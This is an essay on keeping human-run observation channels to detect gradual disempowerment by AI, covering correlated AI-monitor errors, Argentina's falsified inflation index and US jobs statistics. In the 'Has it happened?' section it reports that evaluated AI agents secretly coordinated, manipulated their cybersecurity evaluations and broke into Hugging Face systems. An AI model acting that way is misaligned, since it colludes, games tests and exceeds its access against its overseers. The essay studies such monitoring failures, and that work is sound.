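# Keeping Non-AI Channels for Observing Shifts in Societal Power

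## The case for channels that do not pass through AI

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar picture of an AI system that suddenly seizes control. Whether people noticed such a change would depend on observation channels, the routes by which facts about society reach the public, such as newspapers, opinion surveys and official statistics. AI systems now do part of the work in many of these channels, which has led to a proposal to keep some non-AI channels, in which people still do the steps that could change the finding. The usual candidates are human journalism, surveys, ethnography (long first-hand observation of how a group lives or works), court records and labor statistics.

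The proposal is compatible with heavy use of AI elsewhere. It aims to keep more than one channel for observing the same fact, so that people can notice when one fails.

### What someone would have to measure

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function. In the US, for example, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor for over a century. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need for people. Deliberate steering then weakens too, since a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its voters. Competition between firms and between states is enough to cause this, even if no AI system plots anything.

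In the milder version of the scenario, the usual indicators may look good throughout, with GDP growing, crime falling and elections taking place on schedule, while fewer and fewer decisions depend on what any person wants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where people may lose control so subtly that nobody notices until their authority is gone.

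Kulveit and colleagues list things to track in section 6.2 of their paper. Their economic indicators include labor's share of GDP, a separate "AI share" of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. Their political indicators are the complexity of legislation (a proxy for whether people can still understand it), AI's role in courts, policy-making and security services, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They also want early warning of effects spilling from one domain into another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying. They concede that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points".

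They don't say who should do the measuring. Anyone can read the statute book, but the information on almost everything else on the list is held by a company or a government department. A firm knows which decisions its software makes, and the company behind a chatbot knows who talks to it and for how long. When outsiders do measure these things, they often need AI to do it. For example, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated about 9% of US news articles in part or in full. That estimate came from running AI-detection software over the articles.

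Older measures of political power rely more on people. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, describes 155 indicators for 174 countries in its *GSoD Indices Methodology v10* (2026). The indicators draw on expert surveys, coding by research groups and observational data. They were designed for a world in which people hold office, and a country could probably keep good scores even if AI drafted all its laws. Newer measures focus on AI directly. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather indicators of AI's influence in the economy, culture and the state. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* includes a country index that handles missing data by counting an indicator only for countries that have it, so a government loses no points for not publishing data.

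David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, raises another difficulty in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, which is that AI adoption is not the same as disempowerment. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may simply get more done. Krueger suggests supplementing usage figures with interviews and with people's own reports of whether they feel less in charge. He would also test whether supervisors rubber-stamp AI decisions by planting some they ought to reject. A reader replied that planted errors mainly catch the failures a tester expects, and miss the supervisor who sees the problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability. AI companies hold the usage figures, which are the easy part of the measurement, but the evidence that would separate harmful use from harmless use has to come from people.

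### Five steps, and where AI enters them

An observation channel has five steps: collection, classification, analysis, writing and distribution. For example, a researcher who wants to measure the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make might collect the facts by interviewing finance directors. She then classifies each decision by whether the director made it with a model's advice or signed off on the model's proposal. She analyzes a few hundred interviews to estimate the share for all large companies. Someone writes up the result, which then has to reach readers, some of whom will see only a chatbot's two-sentence summary.

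AI can help at every step, but the damage it can do varies. A word that software mishears can be checked against the recording, but if a model conducts the interviews and never asks who could have overruled the software, there is no answer to go back to. Errors are hardest to notice in classification, where a model that counts every signed document as a human decision will make the same mistake across ten thousand documents and still produce an orderly total. Bad writing leaves the underlying figures intact, and bad distribution does not damage the report, though it may mean that nobody reads it.

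"Non-AI" is a matter of degree, and the label means little until someone lists the steps it covers. Two papers on this subject show the range. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how far AI forecasters make the same mistakes, and used language models to sort the forecasting questions into topics. It supported the sorting by showing that two machine runs largely agreed (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its own findings give reason to discount that kind of agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used an AI system for help with the writing, but took the correct answers from 100 human annotators per item. Using AI for writing help is much safer than using it to sort the questions, because a person can check the prose against the numbers.

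### The arithmetic of a second opinion

The argument for non-AI channels has four premises. First, AI tools share errors, so several can miss the same thing. Second, the makers and operators of these tools are among those whose power observers need to track. Third, human channels fail for different reasons than AI tools do. Fourth, keeping human channels is affordable.

A small example shows how the first and third of these work together. Suppose that two AI monitors watch for some shift in power, and each misses it 10% of the time. Half of those misses come from a shared cause, such as the same training data, which blinds both monitors at once. When that cause is absent, each monitor still misses about 5.3% of the time, independently of the other (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). The chance that both miss is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5%. Adding a third monitor of the same kind reduces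 only the second term, which is already about 0.3%. Adding a human channel that misses 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, multiplies the whole sum by 0.3, so the chance that every channel misses falls to about 1.6%.

| Who is watching | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Two AI monitors with unrelated errors | 1.0% |
| Two AI monitors with the shared cause | 5.3% |
| Three AI monitors with the shared cause | 5.0% |
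| Two AI monitors and an independent human channel | 1.6% |
| The same, if the shared cause also blinds the human channel half the time | 2.6% |
| The same, if the shared cause always blinds the human channel | 5.1% |

A channel that misses three times as many shifts as either monitor thus helps more than any number of additional monitors. The last two rows show that this benefit depends less on the human channel's general accuracy than on how often it misses shifts that the AI monitors have all missed. Suppose that the reporters who make up the human channel find their leads in AI summaries of the same data. They still miss 30% of shifts overall, so their own record looks no different, but they now miss the shifts that the AI monitors also miss, which are the ones they were needed to catch.

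The table also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a shift occurs in one year out of twenty, the AI monitors never raise a false alarm, and the human channel raises one in 10% of the years without a shift. When the human channel alone reports a shift, it is right only about 2% of the time, because the AI monitors seldom miss a shift and most years have none. If the human channel's false alarm rate falls to 1%, it is right about 16% of the time. A lone human report is therefore a reason to investigate, and redundancy helps only if somebody has the time and standing to do so.

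### How far language models share errors

For two checkers that judge false claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept the same one as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With two error rates of 10% this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ, so the example above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Is that realistic? Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) by reading verdicts from their internal activations. By one method the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. The obvious remedy, to get the second monitor from another company, hardly helped: both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across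 them, and by another method of reading the activations the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), converts the number of voters k and their average correlation ρ into a number of effectively independent votes. The nine models had 2.2 effective votes, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would have fewer than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Ten human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same tasks. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most human annotators gave, so errors shared by most of them were not counted.

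A large pool of models can fail together more often than pairwise comparisons suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all members of a pool fail at once, then measured how often this happened with 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate the pairwise figures predicted. That is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a mistake shared by every model. Models also shared mistakes in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

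None of these tasks resembles noticing that a parliament has lost influence. They have known answers, so they can be scored. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. More capable models make fewer errors, but earlier work that Gorbett and colleagues cite found that their errors are also more alike.

The measurements also depend on the baseline, meaning how often one expects independent models to agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models which both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts, even without a common cause. When they added question difficulty to the baseline, the "monoculture" that earlier studies had reported shrank sharply and in places turned slightly negative. They proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.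 The results also depend on which models are studied, because an analyst has to infer difficulty from their answers, and a blind spot that all the models share looks like a set of hard questions. In one collection of 72 models, Jo and colleagues could not tell shared blind spots from hard questions. In a more varied collection of 451, they concluded that some monoculture remained, because the models clustered by developer and not by subject.

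Part of this dispute does not matter to someone who wants to avoid missing a shift, because if every monitor misses it, the result is the same whatever the reason. But the reason does affect the remedy. If the monitors fail because the shift is hard to see, people may fail too, and the bottom rows of the table apply. Kohli's method is the more useful one here because it measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. On the main dataset, the panel fell 22 percentage points short of what independent voting would have achieved, and difficulty in that sense explained only about 7% of the shortfall (13.5% with finer categories). On the other datasets, finer categories explained up to about a third, so human disagreement still left most of the shortfall unexplained.

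Shared errors can also arise earlier, when researchers choose what to study and how. Messeri and Crockett argued in 2024 that widespread AI use in science may produce "monocultures of knowing", where everyone investigates the same way. Tools favor what is quantitative and easy to scale, strip out local detail, and carry their makers' choices about sources and definitions into thousands of projects. Researchers then converge on what the tools handle well while believing they are exploring widely. In research on disempowerment, the danger would be collecting many figures on AI spending but very little evidence on whether a town clerk can still refuse what the software recommends.

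*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) tested part of this worry in a simulation. Simulated scientists searched for good combinations of yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depended on several others. An AI adviser that recommended the same best practice to everyone helped only when its part of the problem was independent of the rest and the scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise, the community settled too early on mediocre solutions. Advice tailored to each team's situation preserved variety and helped under many more conditions. This is the best reason to doubt that AI tools must always share errors, because the loss of variety depended on how the adviser was designed. However, the result may not carry over to real scientists, and tailored advice for different teams can still come from the same model.

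### Owners, bias and cost

AI companies gain when AI takes over more work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to spend some of the gains on influencing policy and public opinion. The same companies decide which sources their models treat as reliable and how the models word an answer about job losses. These choices could distort answers without anyone intending it. However, the companies' interest in the outcome is not evidence that they distort answers. They are also rivals, so none has a reason to make its model protect another, and anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Competition guards against favoritism toward a single company, but less well against a view that suits all of them, such as that AI adoption is going smoothly. Human channels have interested owners too, since governments run statistical offices and rich people own newspapers. The argument about owners'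 interests therefore supports having a spread of owners with different interests, which is not quite the same as preferring human work.

Some direct evidence supports the premise that human channels fail for different reasons than AI does. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the models strongly tended to be right and wrong on the same ones, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. The correlation between people and any single model was only 0.26 to 0.34.

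Under the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, if an AI monitor misses 10%, a human channel misses 30%, and the correlation between them is 0.3, the human channel catches about 29% of what the monitor misses. An independent human channel would catch 70%, and a second AI monitor, on the assumptions of the earlier example, would catch 47%. Correlations measured on images may not carry over to politics, but the calculation shows that even a small amount of common cause can remove most of the benefit of independence. The case for any particular human channel therefore has to rest on how that channel works.

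One cause that AI and human errors share is that models learn from what people have written. Spiro found that the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work reports among human forecasters. But the models' pattern of bias across topics already resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87, though this is a weak result because it covers only five topics. Spiro found no influence of AI on human forecasts after adjusting for everyone moving toward the truth, but this is weak evidence because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. As journalists, survey staff and officials use AI more in their work, more of their errors will have the same origin.

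Human channels also have ordinary faults. Reporters follow one another to the same stories, interviewers miss people who do not answer the door, and officials record only what their forms cover. Human channels are also slow. This matters less if disempowerment is gradual, because a yearly survey can detect a shift that takes a decade, though it would be of little use for one that takes eighteen months.

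The argument is weakest on cost. Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, want public and private funders to support journalists, librarians, editors and academics as stewards of knowledge. They also want funders to create "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of foundational material that people have vetted and institutions protect. The recommendation carries some weight because it comes from researchers at an AI developer, but it does not supply the money. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for pessimism, which is that the more value a restraint on AI gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They also expect people to stop training for tasks that AI seems likely to take over. If they are right, nobody could close a human channel and reopen it in a crisis, because there would be no trained interviewers or court reporters to staff it. Surveys also become more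 expensive as response rates fall.

A human check can be small, which makes its cost less daunting. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges rated 200 answers from medical chatbots. Because agreement among AI judges shows consistency and not correctness, three people also rated 50 of the answers without seeing the AI ratings. Researchers can similarly use a modest human sample to correct machine labels in large datasets. This saves money on classification, but someone still has to collect the facts, which is usually the main expense.

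### Better AI tools for the public

*Design sketches* (February 2026), from the research group Forethought, accepts that gradual disempowerment is hard to notice but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, proposing three AI tools to widen public understanding. The first would answer questions about the future with well-calibrated probabilities, as easily as a search engine answers queries now. The second would simulate hundreds of scenarios to show what might follow from a decision. The third would automate the work of open-source investigators, who use public evidence to work out what powerful actors are doing. Readers could then click on any official statement to see the likely motives behind it.

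Forethought's position has much in its favor. Governments and large companies already employ analysts, while most citizens have none. Much of the relevant evidence, such as financial disclosures and organizational charts, is public but goes unread because reading it takes too long. If AI progress moves faster than human institutions, a human channel may deliver its findings too late to be useful. The arithmetic can also support Forethought's position. If better tools cut the probability of the shared cause in the earlier example from 5% to 1%, two AI monitors both miss only 1.3% of the time, a lower rate than adding the human channel achieves. Forethought acknowledges that the most important information is often private, that users may trust the tools too much, and that the people with the most to hide could use them too.

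It is hard to know whether the shared cause has shrunk. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agreement among AI agents may provide little independent evidence, and suggests drawing reviewers from different operators and model families and recording each judgment before any of them sees the others'. Those measures stop agents from copying one another, but they cannot remove an error that all the agents learned in training. Forethought has a better answer for forecasting, because anyone can score the predictions once the questions resolve. But a forecast about wages resolves when somebody publishes a wage figure, and an automated investigator needs filings and interviews. If AI produced those as well, the score would measure agreement between AI systems. The two proposals therefore compete for money and attention more than they contradict each other, and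 Forethought's tools would be among the main users of whatever non-AI channels survive.

### Has it happened?

None of the research described here documents a case in which AI-produced accounts of society hid a shift in power. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and make a forecast, and the studies of shared error concern test questions. The closest incident is smaller and of a different kind. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity evaluations found a way to communicate and organized efforts to manipulate those evaluations. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn about the evaluation system. These AI systems interfered with a measurement of themselves, but the incident does not show that anyone was misled about who holds power in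 a society, and it became public within weeks.

The absence of a known case of AI concealing a shift in power offers some reassurance, because many people now look for AI failures and publish them. But a successful concealment would leave no trace in the AI-produced accounts that hid the shift. People would discover it when a census, a court file or a reporter's interviews contradicted those accounts, so the search for cases depends on the same channels whose upkeep is in question. In the well-documented examples of official measurements hiding a change from the public, governments were responsible, not AI models. One example is Argentina's price index, which outsiders exposed using their own measurements.

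## Argentina's price index, 2007 to 2015: what spare measurements did

From early 2007 until December 2015, INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute, published inflation figures that were far too low. They came from its consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services, weighted by household spending on each. AI played no part, but the episode tested redundancy because politicians took over the main channel while other channels kept measuring inflation.

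### The takeover of INDEC

Annual inflation reached 12.3% in 2005. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that during 2006 the government pressed INDEC's staff for methods that would lower the reported rate. The government wanted to know which shops the price collectors visited, and wanted them to use controlled prices even for goods those shops did not have in stock. In January 2007 Beatriz Paglieri, an assistant to the domestic trade secretary Guillermo Moreno, arrived at INDEC. By February she had replaced Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index.

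INDEC estimated each month's inflation as the month went on. *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024), the prosecutors' argument at Moreno's later trial, gives the estimates for January 2007. The third week's estimate was 2.1%, then 1.5% after Paglieri came. The fourth week's estimate, after Bevacqua and another director were removed, was 1.1%, the same figure INDEC published for the month.

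INDEC's own employees were the first to expose this, telling the public what had happened and protesting every month. INDEC stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the index, and announced that it had changed its methods without ever disclosing how. Outsiders could no longer check the index from its parts, so they had to measure prices themselves.

### Who else was measuring

Provincial statistics offices had their own price collectors and published their own indices. The federal government pressed them to alter or stop these indices, but provinces not politically allied with it kept publishing theirs. Cavallo and colleagues later combined nine of the provincial indices into one.

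Private consultancies collected prices for small baskets of goods. Bevacqua led one of these efforts after her dismissal, applying INDEC's old method to prices in Buenos Aires. In August 2006, a few months before the takeover, Torcuato Di Tella University had started a monthly survey asking households how much inflation they expected over the next year. By the end of 2007, expected inflation in surveys of this kind had reached 30%, while official inflation stayed below 9.7%.

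Even INDEC's other statistics were inconsistent with its price index. In late 2012 the index showed inflation of about 10%, but its GDP deflator (the price measure used to separate real growth from rising prices) showed about 20%, and its wage series showed growth of nearly 30%. Officials could not easily have lowered the deflator to match the index, because a deflator of 10% would have implied that the economy was growing by more than 15% a year.

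### Cavallo's supermarket index

The economist Alberto Cavallo made the most thorough outside measurement, which he began as part of his doctorate. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he used software that visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain every day from October 2007 to March 2011 and recorded the price of everything on sale, about 11,500 prices a day. The software found each price by the formatting code around it on the page and used no AI in the present sense.

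For each category of goods, such as milk, Cavallo took the geometric mean of the day's price changes,

R = (∏ pᵢ,ₜ / pᵢ,ₜ₋₁)^(1/n),

where pᵢ,ₜ is the price of product i on day t and n is the number of products in the category. Multiplying these daily changes together gives an index for the category. He then averaged the categories using INDEC's own weights, and compared the result with INDEC's figures for the same kinds of goods, which made up almost half of the official basket.

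A gap between the online and official figures could have meant that supermarket websites are a poor guide to inflation, so Cavallo ran the same comparison in four other Latin American countries, with one supermarket in each.

| Country | Official inflation (annual average, %) | Online inflation (annual average, %) | Gap (points) | Correlation of the annual rates over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 8.38 | 20.14 | +11.76 | 0.84 |
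| Brazil | 5.91 | 4.72 | −1.19 | 0.09 |
| Chile | 3.19 | 3.00 | −0.19 | 0.97 |
| Colombia | 3.73 | 4.88 | +1.15 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 29.38 | 27.43 | −1.95 | −0.08 |

In each comparison country outside Argentina, the method came within two percentage points of the official average. Venezuela is the most important comparison because it shows that the method still worked when inflation was high. The comparison countries are weaker evidence on timing, since the online and official annual rates hardly moved together in Brazil and Venezuela. In Argentina the two rates moved together well, and only the official level was wrong.

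Cavallo also checked whether his choice of retailer or products could explain the gap between online and official inflation. The results were much the same for a second, online-only supermarket with richer customers, and for an index of the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. For the 45 foods in the official subsistence basket, prices rose 91% online and 31% according to INDEC. Even when he used only the product in each narrow group whose price had risen least over the whole period, which no statistics office could identify in advance, the resulting inflation rate was still often twice the official one.

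The online inflation rate divided by three reproduced the official series best. Cavallo suspected that someone was changing the total at the end of the calculation, where only a handful of people would see it. The prosecutors' outline instead lists testimony about caps and patches in INDEC's software in early 2007. Both accounts may be true, for different years. Outside measurement could establish how large the distortion was, but evidence of how it was done had to come from people who had worked at INDEC.

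### Why agreement was strong evidence

The main unofficial measures all came out higher than INDEC's, by about 10 percentage points on average. The government objected that its critics' samples were small and unrepresentative. This was a fair objection to any one measure, but small samples err in both directions.

These measures were also prone to different errors. A supermarket might have raised its online prices faster than its store prices, but that would not have affected the prices collected in the province of Mendoza, nor would a careless provincial office have affected the prices on a website. It is hard to think of an error that would have pushed up all of the measures at once, so prices were probably rising faster than INDEC reported.

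The timing of the divergence strengthened the case. The combined provincial index had tracked the official one until January 2007, the month the government intervened in INDEC. The earlier match was partly by design, because Cavallo and colleagues chose the provincial weights to produce it, but that cannot explain why the indexes diverged that month.

There were fewer independent measurements than indices. Bevacqua's index borrowed some of its 2007 data from Mendoza's provincial index and from a private firm that may have been Cavallo's. Household expectations in 2007 followed the unofficial estimates that newspapers printed, so the survey partly measured press coverage. One unofficial index, from a think tank with close ties to the government, agreed with the official figures and showed inflation of about 10%. That left perhaps three separate efforts to collect prices, by the provinces,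 the consultancies and Cavallo, which were enough to cast doubt on the official index.

Cavallo's index was the most automated of the three measurements and the hardest to suppress. Software collected the prices, most of the sorting came from the supermarket's own web pages, and Cavallo chose the method and the weights. The government could not interfere with the collection because it took place remotely. This counts against a simple preference for human work in observation channels, since the index was protected by its distance from the people whose figures it checked.

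### What it cost to keep measuring

Firms that measured inflation within the government's reach had a harder time. In February 2011 Moreno gave more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines, and INDEC itself reviewed the answers, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentina*. Most refused to explain them. The government then fined eight firms under a law against misleading commercial information, according to Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies*. Orlando Ferreres's firm, the best known of them, was fined 500,000 pesos, then about $122,000.

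The pressure spread to people who used the figures. Judges had been relying on private estimates to set child support and back pay. Jorge Todesca, one of the economists under attack, said Moreno wanted the consultancies to name those judges. Stabroek News' *Argentina economists fight data crackdown* (2011) quotes his complaint that the government was now "meddling with the judiciary".

The consultancies got around the fines by releasing their estimates through Congress. From May 2011, opposition members, who were immune from prosecution, published a monthly average of the private estimates without saying which firm had supplied which number. The average for July that year was 1.62%, double the official rate, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's Congress 'inflation index' for July, 1.62%, doubles the official rate* (2011). This kept a figure in the news, but the figure was weaker evidence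 because readers could not inspect the method behind an anonymous estimate.

The courts eventually protected the consultancies. One judge rejected the fines in May 2011, but the government filed criminal charges against a consultancy that July and threatened others with prosecution in September. It became known only in May 2013 that four of the five chambers of the federal administrative appeals court had quashed the fines, as the law firm Marval reported in *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013). The provinces had less protection because they depended on tax money from the federal government. By the time Cavallo's paper appeared, seven provinces had announced that they would stop publishing their indices.

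### From detection to correction

In March 2008, Cavallo put a daily price index on a public website, where anyone in Argentina could get a better inflation figure than the official one. The official index did not change until almost eight years later.

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must give it accurate data. In July 2011 the IMF (2011) welcomed Argentina's promise to improve its figures. In February 2012 the IMF (2012) regretted the lack of progress, and in February 2013 the IMF (2013) formally censured Argentina. Argentina missed the accompanying deadline, and the fund set a new timetable. In January 2014 INDEC introduced a new index. Its monthly rates were at first similar to the unofficial ones but diverged again within a few months. That April the government stopped publishing the official poverty index.

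The falsification ended when the opposition candidate Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. He put Todesca in charge of INDEC. Todesca suspended the index and brought Bevacqua back as technical director. She said in January 2016 that a new index would take eight months, and she lost her job again in February.

Exposing the false inflation figures achieved little for years. Cavallo's explanation was that the government had probably meant to hide a temporary rise in inflation, then found the lie harder to admit with every year that passed. Voters did not force the government to correct the figures either. Cristina Kirchner won the 2011 presidential election with 54% of the vote, even though inflation statistics were front-page news.

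The spare measurements helped people protect themselves. In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,138 people in an online survey, giving most of them a real inflation figure and saying whether its source was official or unofficial. People told that an official indicator stood at 10% responded much like those told that an unofficial one stood at 20%, adding back roughly the amount the government had taken off. The respondents were much better educated than most Argentines and less likely to have voted for Kirchner, so the result may overstate how well the public as a whole corrected the official figures.

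A family could allow for false inflation figures when it negotiated the rent, but private corrections of this kind could not change official calculations that used those figures. The government paid less on its inflation-linked bonds. The official poverty rate in early 2011 was 9.9%, while Cavallo estimated that accurate food prices would have put it at 25.9%.

The courts have taken even longer to settle legal responsibility. In August 2024, a court convicted Moreno and Paglieri and gave each a suspended three-year sentence and a six-year ban from public office, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *INDEC case Guillermo Moreno sentenced to 3 years imprisonment*. An appeal court upheld Moreno's conviction in 2025. In September 2026, judges left in place an order for the trial court to re-examine whether the time limit for prosecution had run out, according to Kruger's *Casación rechazó un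 recurso fiscal y ahora un tribunal deberá revisar*.

INDEC's independence is in dispute again. MercoPress' *Argentina's stats chief quits as Milei's government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) reports that INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 when President Javier Milei's government postponed an updated price index. The complaint this time is that the index is out of date, which is much less serious than falsifying it.

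### Where the analogy with AI is weak

Argentina's government deliberately falsified a single number from a specific date, and the statisticians who lost their jobs over it could describe the deception to reporters and later to a court. A gradual loss of human influence might have no clear starting date or witnesses like these.

Prices are also unusually easy to check. Shops display them, everyone pays them, and economists broadly agree on how to average them. The share of a company's decisions that software makes is harder to check, because nobody displays it and households can't compare an official figure with their own experience.

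Argentina was the harder case in one respect, because the government fined people who contradicted its figures. Nobody would have the same motive to do so if AI-produced accounts of society went wrong by accident. But the Argentine falsification happened inside a single institute and did not change the prices on the shelves or on the supermarket's website. An error in a widely used AI model could enter the official index, the consultancies' estimates and the newspaper reports together, leaving no 10-point gap between them to reveal it.

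## The US monthly jobs report and its private substitutes

Early each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Department of Labor, publishes the unemployment rate and an estimate of how many jobs employers added or cut. If AI were pushing people out of paid work across the economy, these figures should show it. People still collect many of the survey answers, and months later the BLS corrects its jobs estimate using a nearly complete count. Argentina's price index had no comparable count to correct it. Private companies now publish rival figures based on payroll software and online profiles, which makes it possible to test whether cheaper figures could replace the official ones.

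### Two surveys and a slower count

The unemployment rate comes from the household survey, the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for BLS. It uses a probability sample, in which every household has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Interviewers visit or telephone about 60,000 eligible households and ask about the week that includes the 12th of the month. A household takes part for four months, is left out for eight and returns for four more. A person counts as unemployed if she did no work that week, was available for work and had looked for a job within the previous four weeks.

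The number of jobs comes from the employer survey, formally the Current Employment Statistics. *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* (Manning and Mance) describes a sample of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites. BLS has only 9 to 16 days to collect answers before it starts on the first estimate. It compares each responding worksite's staff this month with its staff last month, then applies that growth rate to the previous total for the industry. *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026) calls this work labor-intensive because analysts review individual answers, go back to respondents with questions and apply strict rules to outliers.

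The sample does not yet include firms that opened last month, and firms that have closed seldom reply. Manning and Mance of BLS write that reaching a new firm takes at least a year. BLS fills the gap with the net birth-death model, a forecasting formula fitted to about five years of past openings and closings. Decker calculates that in recent years the model has accounted for well over half of the private job gains that BLS published.

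BLS then corrects its estimate in two stages, first by adding late survey answers. Among employers that have agreed to take part, the share reporting rises from about 60% at the first release to about 90% at the third. The second, larger correction uses the records of state unemployment-insurance systems, to which nearly every employer must report. These records cover about 97% of jobs, against about 26% for the survey, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each February, BLS resets its job count for the previous March to match this fuller count, known as the benchmark. The revisions to the July 2023 figure show how much an estimate can change.

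| When BLS published it | What had been added | Jobs gained in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | First survey answers | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | Later answers | 157,000 |
| October 2023 | Still later answers | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | Benchmark for March 2023 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | Benchmark for March 2024 | 148,000 |

The benchmark corrects less than its coverage suggests because it fixes the level of employment only once a year. BLS spreads the correction evenly over the preceding months, so a misleading movement in one month's figure can stay in the record permanently. The unemployment rate has no benchmark, since no government file lists everyone who wants a job. Decker points out that the lack of large revisions to the rate is therefore not evidence of its accuracy. The insurance records also leave out the self-employed and most gig workers, and Decker mentions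 concerns about how much these records have been revised lately.

### Where software already decides

BLS determines whether someone is unemployed by applying fixed rules to her answers to fixed questions, so no model has to interpret those answers. But she describes her occupation in her own words, and someone has to assign the description one of several hundred codes. Statistical offices increasingly use software for this kind of work. BLS has gone furthest in a separate annual survey of workplace injuries, where machine learning has coded written descriptions since the mid-2010s and now assigns most of the codes.

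A systematic mistake in coding occupations would not change the unemployment rate, but it would distort the breakdown by type of work, which someone looking for AI's effects needs most. The yearly benchmark does not review occupations and would not reveal the mistake, because BLS gets only employment and wages from the insurance records. Industry codes are better protected. While preparing two recent benchmarks, BLS found that it had classified some worksites under the wrong industry and reconstructed the affected estimates, according to GAO.

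The birth-death model is an ordinary statistical model, but it shares a weakness with AI tools. It projects the past forward, so it errs most when the economy changes direction. BLS publishes the model's contribution every month and, a year later, what the contribution should have been, so anyone can see how wrong the model was. A statistical office that uses AI to code occupations could likewise regularly publish how the AI's codes compare with those that trained people assign to the same survey answers.

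Software may soon influence who gets interviewed as well. The Census Bureau is studying methods that use a household's characteristics and earlier contacts to predict whether another visit will probably produce an interview. Using them would save money, but if the predictions steer interviewers away from people who are hard to reach, the survey will collect even less information about them than it does now.

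### Fewer people answer

Between October 2015 and September 2025, the response rate (the share of those selected who answer) fell from 87% to 69% in the household survey and from 62% to 42% in the employer survey. The 90% figure for late answers is higher only because it leaves out employers that refused to take part or stopped replying long ago.

The household sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. BLS calculates in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. The US labor force is roughly 170 million, so a change of 0.1 percentage point in the unemployment rate means 170,000 people. BLS therefore warns that a net change of fewer than 50 answers could move the headline rate by that much.

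In April 2025 BLS relaxed its precision goal for the unemployment rate. The old goal required a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points to be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance, while the new one requires this only for a change of 0.3 points. BLS had met the old goal every month from fiscal year 2020 through 2025, but relaxed it because officials expected to start missing it. The loss of precision is tolerable for someone tracking a shift over ten years, because averaging many months removes most of the random error.

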